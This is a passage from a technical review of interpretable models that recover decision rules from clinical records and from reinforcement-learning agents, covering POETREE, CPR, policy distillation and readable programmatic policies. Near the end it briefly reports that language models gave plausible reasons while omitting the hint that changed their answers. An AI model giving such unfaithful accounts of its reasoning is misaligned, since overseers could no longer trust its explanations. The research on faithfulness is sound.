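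Pace and colleagues argue that these visits may reveal flaws in care because the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events it predicts with 90% certainty happen about 90% of the time. Their own figures cast doubt on that calibration. If the model were well calibrated, at most 10% of the visits where it predicted a scan with at least 90% certainty would lack one. These exceptions make up 8.4% of all visits, so at least 84% of all visits would need a prediction that confident. The model would then match at least 83% of the doctors' decisions, but it matched only about 77%. It was therefore probably overconfident at some of these visits.

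### What five clinicians thought

Five practising clinicians in the UK scored how well they could understand the decision-making process from displays of four models. They did not know which one Pace and colleagues had developed. The average scores out of ten were:

| Model | Clarity |
|---|---|
| Static tree (no history) | 9.3 |
| POETREE | 8.3 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 |
| Recurrent network | 0.3 |

All five clinicians preferred POETREE's trees to INTERPOLE's boundaries, and preferred both to the recurrent network. The network's low score is unsurprising, since its display showed the patient's history as rows of eight unlabelled numbers. The static tree scored highest for clarity, but its AUROC on the scan data was only 0.53, little better than chance.

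Five whole-number scores can't average 9.3, so either some clinicians gave fractional scores or not all of them scored every model. More importantly, the clinicians rated their own understanding of the displays, and nobody tested it.

Their comments help explain the scores. They said the flow chart was closest to how they work, which is to rule out possible diagnoses or treatments step by step. They found INTERPOLE's separate disease states hard to apply because many patients fall somewhere on a continuum. Their main criticism of POETREE was that the history summary is hard to interpret.

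### Can anyone read the summary?

This criticism is serious because the summary can move every threshold in the tree. A clinician may see that the temperature threshold is lower than at the last visit, but the summary's eight numbers don't show which past event lowered it.

The problem is smaller on the scan data, though, because each leaf has a fixed summary. If one follows only the most probable path, the summary depends entirely on which leaf the patient reached at the previous visit, so a tree with eight leaves can produce only eight summaries. A researcher could replace each summary's numbers with the name of its leaf and print a separate readable tree for each one. This would not work for the memory used in the synthetic test, where the new summary also depends on the exact values of the old one.

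Deuschel and colleagues object that the summary only adds a constant at each gate and never changes the weights. In the example above, a patient's history can move the threshold for hippocampus size but can't give that size more weight. This is true of each gate, but a shift near the top of the tree can send the patient to a different branch, where other measurements matter. The history can therefore change which of the tree's existing rules applies.

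Marton and Schneider (2025), in *Decision Trees That Remember*, avoid the simplification step by training a tree with one-variable thresholds from the start. Its gates can also apply a threshold to a number in its memory. In their example, the memory stores whether the first input was positive or negative, and the tree uses this information when a signal arrives later. The method and a recurrent network both solved all five of their synthetic tasks perfectly, but they did not test the method on medical records. They describe it as the first decision tree with this kind of recurrence, although POETREE had appeared three years earlier.

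A readable memory would not solve the copycat problem. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the tendency to continue the previous treatment often dominates trees for chronic diseases, and that these trees repeat the same rules in several branches. It therefore uses one tree to predict whether the treatment changes and another to predict which treatment the patient gets. The first tree has to account for the switches, which a single tree can mostly miss without losing much accuracy.

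### The four tests

POETREE explains why Patient C had no further scan by the factors in this case, a severe rating and a small hippocampus on the last scan. The explanation may still leave out a measurement that mattered in the trained tree, as in the example where the readable gate dropped the rating.

It also lets the reader **answer the contrastive question** by comparing Patient C's path with one that leads to a scan. The comparison shows which findings separate the two actions, but not why doctors treat those findings differently, because it does not include costs or benefits.

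POETREE is best at showing **what would have changed the action**. A rating of "questionable" instead of "severe" would have put Patient C on the same path as Patient B, and the reader can find both ratings in the file. Changing an entry from an earlier visit may also change the summary and every later threshold, so someone would have to rerun the model from that visit to see the effect.

**Faithfulness** is POETREE's weakest point. The readable tree can disagree with the trained tree, and the trained tree predicts the doctors' decisions only moderately well. Pace and colleagues note that the tree resembles a published guideline, under which investigations stop once the diagnosis is confirmed. This resemblance makes the rule medically sensible, but doesn't show that these doctors followed it.

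The study's schedule could have produced a similar pattern. According to ADNI's *Schedules and rollovers*, the schedule depends on diagnosis and on whether a participant is new or continuing from an earlier phase. Under the rules ADNI introduced in 2014 for its ADNI2 phase, people who joined with Alzheimer's disease no longer come to the clinic. People who joined before they had dementia are due an MRI every two years, even if they have since been diagnosed with it. Under these rules, whether participants had a scan after a diagnosis depended largely on when they had joined the study.

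## Contextualized Policy Recovery: a new linear rule for each visit

POETREE fits one tree to all patients, with thresholds that depend on the patient's history. Deuschel and colleagues' Contextualized Policy Recovery (CPR) instead produces a new rule for each patient at each visit, which is a weighted sum of the current measurements. CPR is based on the idea that a doctor's practice as a whole is too complicated for a readable model, but any one decision is fairly simple because the patient's history leaves only a few reasonable options.

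### From a history to a set of weights

At each visit, a recurrent network g reads the record up to the previous visit. It outputs an intercept b_t and a list of coefficients w_t, one for each measurement:

(b_t, w_t) = g(z_1, a_1, …, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

A logistic regression then applies these numbers to the current observations z_t:

P(a_t = 1 | h_t) = σ(b_t + w_t · z_t)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, as it does in POETREE's gates. The network computes the coefficients without using z_t, so the current measurements affect the prediction only through the regression. This reflects the assumption that doctors act on the patient's present condition and use the history to judge what that condition means.

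Training is a form of behavioural cloning, with a small penalty that pushes unnecessary coefficients towards zero. A single network is trained on all patients, so it can produce a rule for a history that occurs only once in the data or not at all.

CPR's design comes from *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017). In one task, predicting which households were poor, a network used a satellite image of the area to produce weights for the answers to a household survey, so the same answer could count differently in a city and in the countryside. The paper stresses that these weights make the prediction, as CPR's coefficients do. A LIME explanation plays no part in the prediction it is meant to justify, as *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018) points out.

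### Why stop the antibiotics?

In this example with illustrative numbers, a doctor has to decide whether to continue antibiotics for a patient in intensive care. From the patient's history, the network outputs an intercept of 1.5 and a coefficient of −0.8 for creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. The model expresses each measurement in standard deviations from the average, so the other measurements, which are all average here, add nothing.

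| | Average creatinine | Two standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Creatinine | 0 | −1.6 |
| Log-odds of continuing | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Chance of continuing | 82% | 48% |

If the doctor stops treating the patient with high creatinine, the rule for that visit shows why stopping had become about as likely as continuing. The recorded creatinine reading lowered the log-odds of continuing by 1.6, which cancelled the 1.5 in favour of continuing. If the reading had been less than about 1.9 standard deviations above average (1.5/0.8), continuing would have been the more likely choice.

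It explains a decision to continue much less well. For a patient with average creatinine, the intercept accounts for the entire log-odds of 1.5, and the regression doesn't show where the intercept came from.

### The antibiotic study

Deuschel and colleagues tested CPR on 4,195 patients from the MIMIC-III intensive-care records, leaving out stays of less than three days and patients with gaps in their measurements. Each measurement is a daily average, which can include hours after the patient received antibiotics. They therefore predicted each day's prescription from the previous day's averages, so the "current" measurements are a day old.

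CPR had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.83 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.57 for a logistic regression with the same coefficients for everyone. The readable last step therefore reduces accuracy very little. The large gain over the fixed regression is harder to interpret, because CPR's input includes what the doctor prescribed the day before, while the fixed regression doesn't use the history. On the scan data, CPR's AUROC was 0.72.

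That earlier prescription matters more than anything else in the history. Arranged by similarity, the fitted rules formed three clusters. One contained the rules for the first day, which are identical for all patients because there is no history yet. In the second, 99.8% of the rules belonged to patients who had received antibiotics the day before, and in the third, 99.3% belonged to patients who had not. Intercepts were positive for patients on antibiotics and negative for the rest.

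Prescriptions also changed rarely. The researchers sorted patients into five groups by how their rules developed over four days. Of the 2,938 patients, 1,707 were in the group that always received antibiotics and 384 in the group that never did. For that 71%, repeating the previous day's decision would have been right every time after the first day. The paper gives no AUROC for this rule, so it is unclear how much of CPR's accuracy depends on the measurements a clinician would read.

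Medical protocols rarely recommend less than five days of antibiotics, so an unfinished course is often enough reason to keep prescribing. But on the first day, CPR applies the same rule to every patient, so it can explain the decision to start a course no better than an ordinary logistic regression can.

For patients already on antibiotics, the coefficients for later days link high creatinine to a lower chance of another day of treatment. Deuschel and colleagues suggest that once treatment has begun, doctors turn their attention to side effects, which include kidney damage. Earlier accounts of these decisions had emphasised temperature and white blood cell count.

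The kidney explanation is plausible, but the seven measurements do not include laboratory cultures. If a doctor stopped antibiotics because a culture showed no bacteria, CPR would have to attribute the decision to something else. The explanation for potassium is less convincing. Higher potassium was associated with starting antibiotics, and the paper links this to infection through low sodium, a known marker of infection that was also not among the inputs. One could probably find a plausible medical explanation for most coefficients this way.

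Creatinine also had less influence than in the example above. Its fitted coefficients ranged from about −0.45 to 0.15. With a coefficient of −0.45 and an intercept of 1.5, a patient whose creatinine was two standard deviations above average would still have a 65% chance of continuing. The intercepts ranged from about −1 to 4, so differences between them could easily outweigh the effect of a high creatinine reading.

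### Seven observations and nine

Deuschel and colleagues argue that, because the network shares what it learns across patients, CPR can find unusual treatment decisions that a model of average practice would miss. In one of their two examples, patients with raised creatinine came off antibiotics straight after a first prescription, although they would otherwise probably have continued. In the other, CPR predicted prescriptions for patients under 20 better than either a fixed regression or a pair of regressions, one for patients treated the day before and one for the rest.

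The creatinine group has seven observations, all from the network's training data. CPR's rule for them may reflect a real medical pattern, or the network may have memorized those seven cases. For patients under 20, the rule can be tested on held-out data, but only on nine observations; another 44 are in the training set and 12 in the tuning set. If a model classified eight of nine independent decisions correctly, its true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

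These groups are more useful as a list of patient records to review. A hospital that wanted to know why certain patients came off antibiotics early could start by asking the doctors about those seven.

### Recovering known weights

The researchers also simulated an agent whose coefficients they had set themselves. At each step, the agent saw one number z_t between −2 and 2 and acted with probability σ(θ_t · z_t), apart from some optional noise. The weight θ_t depended on what had happened τ steps earlier:

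θ_t = z_{t−τ} · (2a_{t−τ} − 1) + t/T

T, the length of the sequence, was normally 15 steps, and τ was normally 4. Suppose the agent is halfway through the sequence and the observation four steps ago was 1.5. If the agent acted at that step, the current weight is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If it did not, the weight is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. A current observation of 1 leads to action 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. A higher observation makes action more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, a reversal that shifting a single threshold could not produce.

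Deuschel and colleagues used the simulation to test whether a readable regression is needed at all. One could instead train an ordinary recurrent network and take its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the current observation changes slightly. They compared CPR's coefficients and the network's gradients with the true weights, varying the amount of data, the sequence length, the delay τ and the noise. Overall, CPR's coefficients were closer to the true weights than the gradients were, and its predicted probabilities were also better.

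This is good evidence that CPR can recover weights that depend on the past from as few as 200 sequences. It is weaker as a comparison with black boxes, because the simulated agent follows exactly the kind of rule that CPR fits. The gradients may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper's formula does not specify whether they were slopes of the log-odds or of the probability. Slopes of the probability would differ from the true weights even if the network had learned the rule perfectly. For example, a weight of 2 on the log-odds corresponds to a slope of 0.5 in the probability when the probability is 50%, but only 0.18 when it is 90%.

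The simulated observations were also random, so today's value was unrelated to yesterday's. A real patient's creatinine today is usually close to yesterday's, which makes the coefficients much harder to estimate.

### Why these weights for this patient?

A clinician can read CPR's coefficients but not the network that produces them. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) states that any weighted sum whose weights come from a neural network is as hard to interpret as any other deep network if nothing restricts the weights. Its proposed remedy is to require similar inputs to have similar weights.

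CPR avoids part of this problem because its coefficients depend only on the past. A reader can change today's creatinine to any value and recalculate the prediction by hand with the same coefficients. In the 2018 design, the weights can change with the input, so they are reliable only for small changes to the input.

The role of the patient's history is still difficult to determine. Each visit provides only one set of measurements and one action, which many rules fit equally well. In the creatinine example, a rule with an intercept of −0.1 and a creatinine coefficient of zero would also give the patient with high creatinine a 48% chance of continuing, but it would attribute the decision to the history instead of to creatinine. Which rule the network produces depends on other patients with similar histories. Because those histories include earlier creatinine readings, the network can include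 the effect of a persistently high level in the intercept, where readers of the rule can't see it.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues had warned that an unrestricted network might produce unstable rules that fit individual cases too closely. One of their remedies was to build every rule as a mixture of a few shared ones, which a person could study in advance. CPR does not restrict its rules this way, and although its penalty keeps the coefficients small, it does not require two patients with nearly the same history to have nearly the same rule. Deuschel and colleagues retrained the model on ten resampled versions of the data and report that its accuracy barely changed, but not whether the same patient received the same coefficients each time, which would matter more to someone relying on the explanation.

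The general problem is still unsolved. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) warns that built-in explanations of this kind can reflect spurious correlations unless the designer adds explicit constraints. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of models that adjust to their context, still defines CPR's family of models by their use of an unrestricted network.

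Deuschel and colleagues acknowledge that the network is a black box, but argue that it can take any form without making the regression less readable, and that the regression contains what matters most, the effect of recent information. To find what drives the coefficients, they also fitted two ordinary regressions for the second day in intensive care, one to patients who had received antibiotics the day before and one to those who had not. Each regression resembled an average of CPR's rules for the same patients. Whether a patient was already on antibiotics therefore partly explains that patient's coefficients, but it does not explain why two patients who were both on antibiotics have different ones.

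### The global variant

Their fuller answer is a second version, CPR global, in which past observations and actions enter the sum directly. The log-odds of acting are

w_t · z_t + μ_t

where the running total μ_t replaces the intercept:

μ_t = α · (β_{t−1} · [z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}]) + (1 − α) · μ_{t−1}

The brackets join the previous observations and the previous action into one list, and β_{t−1} contains a weight for each entry. A second recurrent network chooses these weights. The number α, which the user sets, controls how quickly old entries fade. Writing out the recursion gives

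μ_t = α · (β_{t−1} · [z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}]) + α(1 − α) · (β_{t−2} · [z_{t−2}, a_{t−2}]) + …

so every past entry adds an exact amount to today's log-odds.

In the creatinine example, suppose α is 0.5, yesterday's treatment has a weight of 3, and nothing else in the past contributes. Yesterday's treatment then adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which explains the previously unexplained intercept. The model's 48% now comes entirely from two terms, 1.5 for being on antibiotics yesterday and −1.6 for high creatinine.

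The "exact linear effect" of a past entry is the amount it adds to this prediction's log-odds, not how much the prediction would change without it. Suppose the patient had not received antibiotics yesterday. Removing the 1.5 leaves log-odds of −1.6, or a 17% chance of treatment. But yesterday's treatment is also an input to the network that sets today's coefficients. Without it, the creatinine coefficient might be −0.1 instead of −0.8, and the chance of treatment would be 45%. Finding the full change requires running both networks again.

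The global variant thus shows what each past entry contributed, but not why the entry had that weight. It is also slightly less accurate on the antibiotic data, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. Deuschel and colleagues note that errors can build up in the running total. By the sixth day there are 47 terms to read, seven for the current measurements and eight for each of the five earlier days.

Deuschel and colleagues conclude from this version that the latest observations almost always matter most, so the simpler version is enough. Their chart supports this less than they suggest. The scale for the effect of earlier treatment runs to 3.5, while the scales for the measurements go no higher than 1.2. The latest treatment is recent, but the simpler version includes it in the history, which only the black box takes as input.

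A simpler way to show the influence of a patient's history is to summarise it by hand in named quantities, such as the last treatment or the number of previous scans, and use these in an ordinary regression or tree. Matsson and colleagues compared this approach with models that learn their own summaries, including CPR. They used CPR only for the scan decisions because it was developed for choices between two actions. They consider hand-made summaries more transparent because the influence of the past is explicit. The best models with learned summaries were generally more accurate, but the difference was small when the hand-made summary covered more than the current measurements and the last treatment. They do not favour either approach overall, and recommend judging a model by its intended use. In a regression with hand-made summaries, "on antibiotics yesterday" would have one fixed weight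 for all patients. If the effect of creatinine depends on it, the researcher can add a term for the combination, which shows a clinician how much yesterday's prescription changes the weight of today's creatinine.

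## Readable rules for decisions made by AI agents

Researchers can put a trained AI agent back in the same situation with one input changed, which they cannot do with a doctor. They can therefore test a proposed reason for the agent's action, and the reason may prove wrong even if it fits the record of past decisions perfectly.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system called FAX that runs such tests on agents trained to play Crafter, a game of gathering resources and making tools. A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into separate claims. Suppose one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it.

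The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model use it to predict what the agent would do in five altered scenes, then running the agent to check. Predictions from FAX's explanations were right 46% of the time, against 20% for the best existing method. A version that revised its draft without running these tests scored 18%, so the improvement came from the tests, not the rewriting. The 46% is not the share of statements that were true, because each explanation was tested on different scenes. No people took part in the evaluation.

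In one scene, two agents with different goals took the same action under different learned rules. A record of that scene fits both rules, but altering the scene can reveal the difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a description of a language model's internal state can be good enough to reconstruct the state and still be wrong about what the state does.

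Interventions can mislead too. Suppose a driving agent brakes for red lights and for pedestrians, and both are present. Without the pedestrian, the agent would still brake for the red light, so a researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the pedestrian was not a reason to brake. The researcher has to remove each one separately and then both together. An altered scene may also be unlike anything the agent met in training, so the agent's reaction may reveal little about its usual behaviour.

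### Copying an agent into a tree

Testing claims one by one gives no overview of how an agent decides. To get one, researchers often use *distillation*, which trains a readable copy of the agent. Saulières lists 34 works that do this, half of them using decision trees, and 54 works in which the policy is readable from the start.

Distillation is behavioural cloning with an agent in place of the person:

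1. Run the agent and record every state it visits and the action it takes.
2. Describe each state with a list of features.
3. Fit a small model, such as a tree or a weighted sum, that predicts the action from the features.
4. Count how often the copy and the agent choose the same action, preferably in states that the copy did not see in training. This share is the copy's *fidelity*.
5. Let the copy act in the agent's place and compare the rewards they earn.

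An early study shows how much depends on step 2. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, copied two hand-written programs that steered simulated cars through junctions. They knew both programs, so they could check the copies against the real rules. They used eight simple operations, such as finding the next car ahead or subtracting two speeds, to generate 308 candidate features for the tree. Even the most heavily pruned trees they tested predicted more than 90% of actions. Trees predicted much less accurately, and drove badly, when their features left out the junctions or when all the training data came from the smallest track.

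Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, applied distillation to agents they had trained by trial and error with three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). The agents played two Atari games and LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes and fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to all the recorded states as copies of the agent. They also calculated SHAP values but did not use them to fit the copies.

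In LunarLander the features are physical quantities, so the tree is easy to read. In one example, the copy of the PPO agent fires the main engine because the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rotation is below 0.02. The Atari trees are much less informative. A neural network compresses the screen into 16 numbers with no known meaning, and a typical explanation is that feature 13 was above 0.81. A language model prompted to put this path through the tree into plain English could only restate the thresholds.

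The copies' rewards in LunarLander, as a percentage of what the original agent earned, varied widely:

| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it predicts an action's number and rounds it. The left engine is action 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3, so a state halfway between "left" and "right" comes out as "main".

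The DQN row matters most for explanation. The tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the logistic regression received about twice the agent's reward. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense if the goal is a good lander, but a copy that lands far better than the agent is evidently making different decisions, so it is a poor guide to why the agent fired an engine.

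Some of the good results also mean little, because the A2C agent took the same action at every recorded step in both Atari games, so any copy matches it. The trees in the paper are pruned to three levels for legibility, but the scores are for the full trees, which readers do not see.

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out which action a tree would choose in four Ms. Pac-Man states. The study appears to have used a tree from an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which Qian and Zhao (2025) had fitted to only 36 points. The questions match that tree and give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree has thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08 on other features. Whichever tree it used, the study tested only whether people can follow a tree, so it doesn't show whether the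 tree describes the agent.

A decision tree usually has to be bigger to match the original policy more often. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of simulated drones with 97.9% agreement, but each tree had about 1,800 leaves. A person could follow one path, which has at most 15 checks, but could not understand the whole tree. Farooq and Iqbal also used the trees to calculate how often drones would collide. When they ran the original networks, the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is good evidence about collision rates, but it does not show that the tree is right about any particular manoeuvre.

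### Why 98% agreement is not enough

Suppose an agent brakes for red lights and ignores pedestrians. Someone distils it into a tree, but the features they chose include pedestrians and leave out traffic lights. In 1,000 recorded states, the best available rule is "brake if there is a pedestrian":

| What is ahead | States | Agent | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 900 | drives on | drives on |
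| Red light and pedestrian | 80 | brakes | brakes |
| Red light only | 15 | brakes | drives on |
| Pedestrian only | 5 | drives on | brakes |

The copy agrees with the agent in 980 of 1,000 states (98%), but it explains none of the agent's 95 braking decisions correctly. It predicts the wrong action in 15 of them and the right action for the wrong reason in the other 80. Anyone who trusted the copy would hold the false and dangerous belief that the agent stops for pedestrians.

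The average is high because most states are easy. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives more weight to the states that matter by considering how much worse the copy's action is, not just whether it differs. This method would penalise the copy heavily for the 15 missed red lights, but not for the 80 states where it brakes for the wrong reason, because the actions there are identical.

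The objection is therefore correct, but with an agent, a researcher can test the tree's explanation. They can first check that the tree and the agent agree in that state, which exposes the tree's 15 errors. They can then remove the pedestrian and run the agent again. The agent still brakes, so the tree's explanation fails. The tree is best treated as a source of hypotheses about the agent. With a doctor's record, the researcher could not rerun the decision and would have only the 98% agreement to go on.

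### Policies written as programs

If an agent's policy is itself readable, no copy is needed. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, a method for job shop scheduling, the problem of ordering work on machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules for this, such as always starting the shortest operation next. ProRL learns a short program that decides which of five such rules to apply at each moment.

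One of its programs computes a score from five quantities between 0 and 1. If the score is positive, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. With illustrative values, the calculation is:

| Quantity | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | +1.00 |
| LD: gap between the most and least loaded machines | 0.5 | 0.79 | +0.40 |
| AM: share of machines available | 0.5 | −0.84 | −0.42 |
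| AO: share of operations available | 0.3 | 1.20 | +0.36 |
| JD: gap between the jobs with the most and least time remaining | 0.6 | −0.84 | −0.50 |
| ST: gap between the longest and shortest remaining operations | 0.9 | −1.84 | −1.66 |

Each gap is a fraction of the larger value. The paper calls these three quantities "balance", although a high value means imbalance, so someone who relies on the name could misread the program.

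The total is about −0.8, so the program moves on to a second score:

−1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST

This comes to 0.13. Because the result is positive, the program picks the job with the fewest operations left. If it had been negative, the program would have picked the job with the shortest next operation.

This answers most questions about the choice. The program did not favour the job with the most work remaining, mainly because the remaining operations differed widely in length. If ST had been below about 0.45, it would have favoured that job. Between 0.45 and 0.81, it would have chosen the shortest next operation. These thresholds are exact because the program itself makes the decision.

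The program does not explain why the weight on ST is −1.84. Hu and colleagues suggest that when operation lengths vary widely, favouring the job with the most work can tie up machines with long operations. That is plausible, but ProRL found the weights by searching. It makes random changes to the program's structure, tunes the weights of each version, and keeps whichever version gives the shortest schedule.

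Readability did not reduce performance relative to a neural network that chose among the same five rules. ProRL did better on all 16 groups of problems in the two main benchmarks. These figures show how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones, for the smallest and largest problems in one benchmark:

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the simple rules | 17.71% | 7.74% |
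| Neural network choosing among rules | 16.96% | 7.06% |
| ProRL | 9.14% | 1.02% |
| Best neural network that builds schedules directly | 6.50% | 1.70% |
| Conventional solver with a one-hour limit | 0.02% | 3.90% |

On small problems, readable programs perform well below the solver and somewhat below the best network. ProRL took about 22 minutes to train, compared with 70 for the network that chose among rules. But Hu and colleagues trained it on each problem separately, so a factory might have a new program to read for each new problem. The drawbacks of readable policies also vary by method. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) reports nearly perfect performance for its readable policies, but they required much more computation than a neural network.

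Programs also become hard to read as they grow, so Hu and colleagues limited theirs to four levels of conditions. Another option is to make only the top layer readable. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares two policies for the Atari game *Seaquest*: a fully readable one of 16 rules, and one whose two to four rules choose among neural skills. The second needs 3 or fewer checks per decision, compared with about 24 for the first. Its rules explain which skill the agent chose, but not the individual movements within that skill.

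Readers can misunderstand a program even when every line is clear. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a readable program for rolling metal that contains a "conservative" branch. The branch can never run, because an earlier line always ends the calculation. Someone skimming the code could easily cite that branch as the reason for a cautious action.

### Instructions as well as demonstrations

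In these methods, people infer a policy's reasons after training. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets users supply some of the reasons in advance. A user teaches an agent to drive a simulated racing car by demonstrating the driving and giving instructions such as "never leave the road". A language model turns the instructions into a program that fixes which quantities the policy uses and how they connect. Ordinary imitation learning then sets the program's weights from the user's driving.

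For example, the instruction to stay on the road became a variable that measures how far the car is past the edge of the track. The user can read a plain-English summary of the program and watch the agent drive, then add or remove instructions and demonstrations. One participant noticed the word "border" in the summary and used it in the next instruction to define a gentle corner.

The researchers compared this method with a standard neural network trained only on demonstrations, in a study with 34 people, 17 per method. On the training track, the two groups' agents drove about equally fast, with average scores of 51.5 and 49.6. The group that gave instructions needed 44% less demonstration data. Their agents also did better in unfamiliar conditions, by 8.1 points on new tracks, 8.5 from awkward starting positions and 11.0 with noise added to the controls. Users found the two systems equally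 easy to use.

The agents did worse when the language model wrote a program without the instructions, and also when the instructions only determined the inputs to an ordinary network. This is consistent with causal confusion, since a program that has no connection from an irrelevant input to the brakes can't learn to rely on that input.

Stated reasons contain information that actions lack. If a driver says "I slow down for corners", that rules out many other rules that fit the same recording. But the study doesn't show that stated reasons are better evidence than inferred ones, because it measured how well the agents drove, not whether the instructions described how their teachers drove. Someone may say they slow down for corners when they really slow down at the sight of grass. The instruction would still become part of the agent's program, so it could accurately describe the agent but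 not the person who gave it.

The meaning of an instruction also depends on the demonstrations. The instruction determines which factor matters, but the agent learns from the user's driving how much it matters. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a user says "go fast" but drives slowly, the agent takes that slow speed to be fast.

A machine's stated reasons are no more reliable than a person's. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) cites work in which language models gave plausible reasons but never mentioned the hint that had changed their answers. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent and altering it affects the output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a similar standard for robots, requiring that the written reasoning cause their actions rather than merely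 accompany them.

A stated reason is therefore a better starting point than an inferred one, but it must be tested in the same way. For a person, the available test is whether the reason predicts later decisions, especially where competing reasons predict different decisions.

### Explaining a pattern of actions

Some questions cannot be answered well by explaining a single decision. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, and only the repetition needs explaining.

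Their proposal, Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning, makes such a pattern into something one can measure. A *behaviour measure* m(π) is any function that turns a policy π into a number, with higher values for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, it could be the average probability that a car does not slow down, over a fixed set of situations in which another car is close ahead:

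m(π) = average over those situations of [1 − π(slow down | situation)]

If the probabilities of slowing down in three such situations are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the measure is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5. Because the situations are fixed, the researcher can calculate, without running the agent in traffic, how a small change to any of the policy's parameters would change the measure.

The measure only establishes that the pattern exists. To explain the pattern, Rachum and colleagues suggest adapting three existing methods. The first would find the training experiences that raised the measure, the second the inputs that contribute most to it, and the third the smallest policy change that lowers it. They have not implemented any of these.

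They do show how the explanation of a pattern can differ from that of a single act. They trained an agent to drive on a simulated motorway, with a penalty for crashing and rewards for speed and for keeping to the right. It first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and staying in the right-hand lane. Later it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties. But any one of those crashes might have happened because the agent accelerated when another car was close.

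A measure depends heavily on which situations the researcher includes. In an example from Rachum and colleagues, one policy might change lanes to overtake when it is 20 metres behind another car, and a second policy at 10 metres. A measure taken only at 20 metres would wrongly suggest that the second policy rarely overtakes. A policy may also behave strangely in situations it never reaches, and including them would distort the result.

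The same kind of measure could apply to doctors. One example is the average probability that they order no scan after a "questionable" rating, and a clone of their decisions would be enough to estimate it. Finding out which past experiences produced the habit would be much harder, because the files do not record how the doctors were trained.

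## How the transparent models compare on the same decisions

The INTERPOLE, POETREE and CPR papers each tested their own model on tasks selected for that paper. A December 2024 comparison by Matsson and colleagues trained many kinds of model on data from the same patients and scored them all in the same way. The comparison was not completely neutral, because one of the models builds on earlier work by two members of the team.

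### Four diseases, eight versions of the past

The comparison covers four kinds of decision:

- whether to order an MRI scan for 1,605 people in the ADNI study
- which of eight classes of treatment to give 4,391 patients with rheumatoid arthritis
- how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give 20,932 patients with sepsis
- how much fluid and sedative to give 7,977 intensive-care patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)

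For sepsis and COPD, doctors choose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours.

The main question was how to represent a patient's history in a transparent model. Matsson and colleagues give the example of an arthritis patient whose disease activity scores at five visits are 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1. The last three scores show the disease slowly getting worse but leave out the flare at the second visit. The highest score so far, 10.5, includes the flare but doesn't show when it happened.

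The comparison used eight descriptions of the patient. Three used the current measurements, the last treatment, or both. A fourth used running summaries of the whole past, such as totals. Three more combined these summaries with the last treatment and the measurements from the current visit alone, the last two visits, or the last three. The eighth was the full history, which the model had to summarise.

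Logistic regression and decision trees used the hand-made descriptions. POETREE's tree, CPR and a prototype model, which compares each patient with a few typical cases, used the full history. A recurrent network served as the main black-box benchmark. These are the average AUROCs over five random splits of the data, with totals as the running summaries:

| Model and input | ADNI scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
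|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, current measurements | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Regression, last treatment | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Regression, both | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Regression, both plus running totals | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Best readable model of any kind | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

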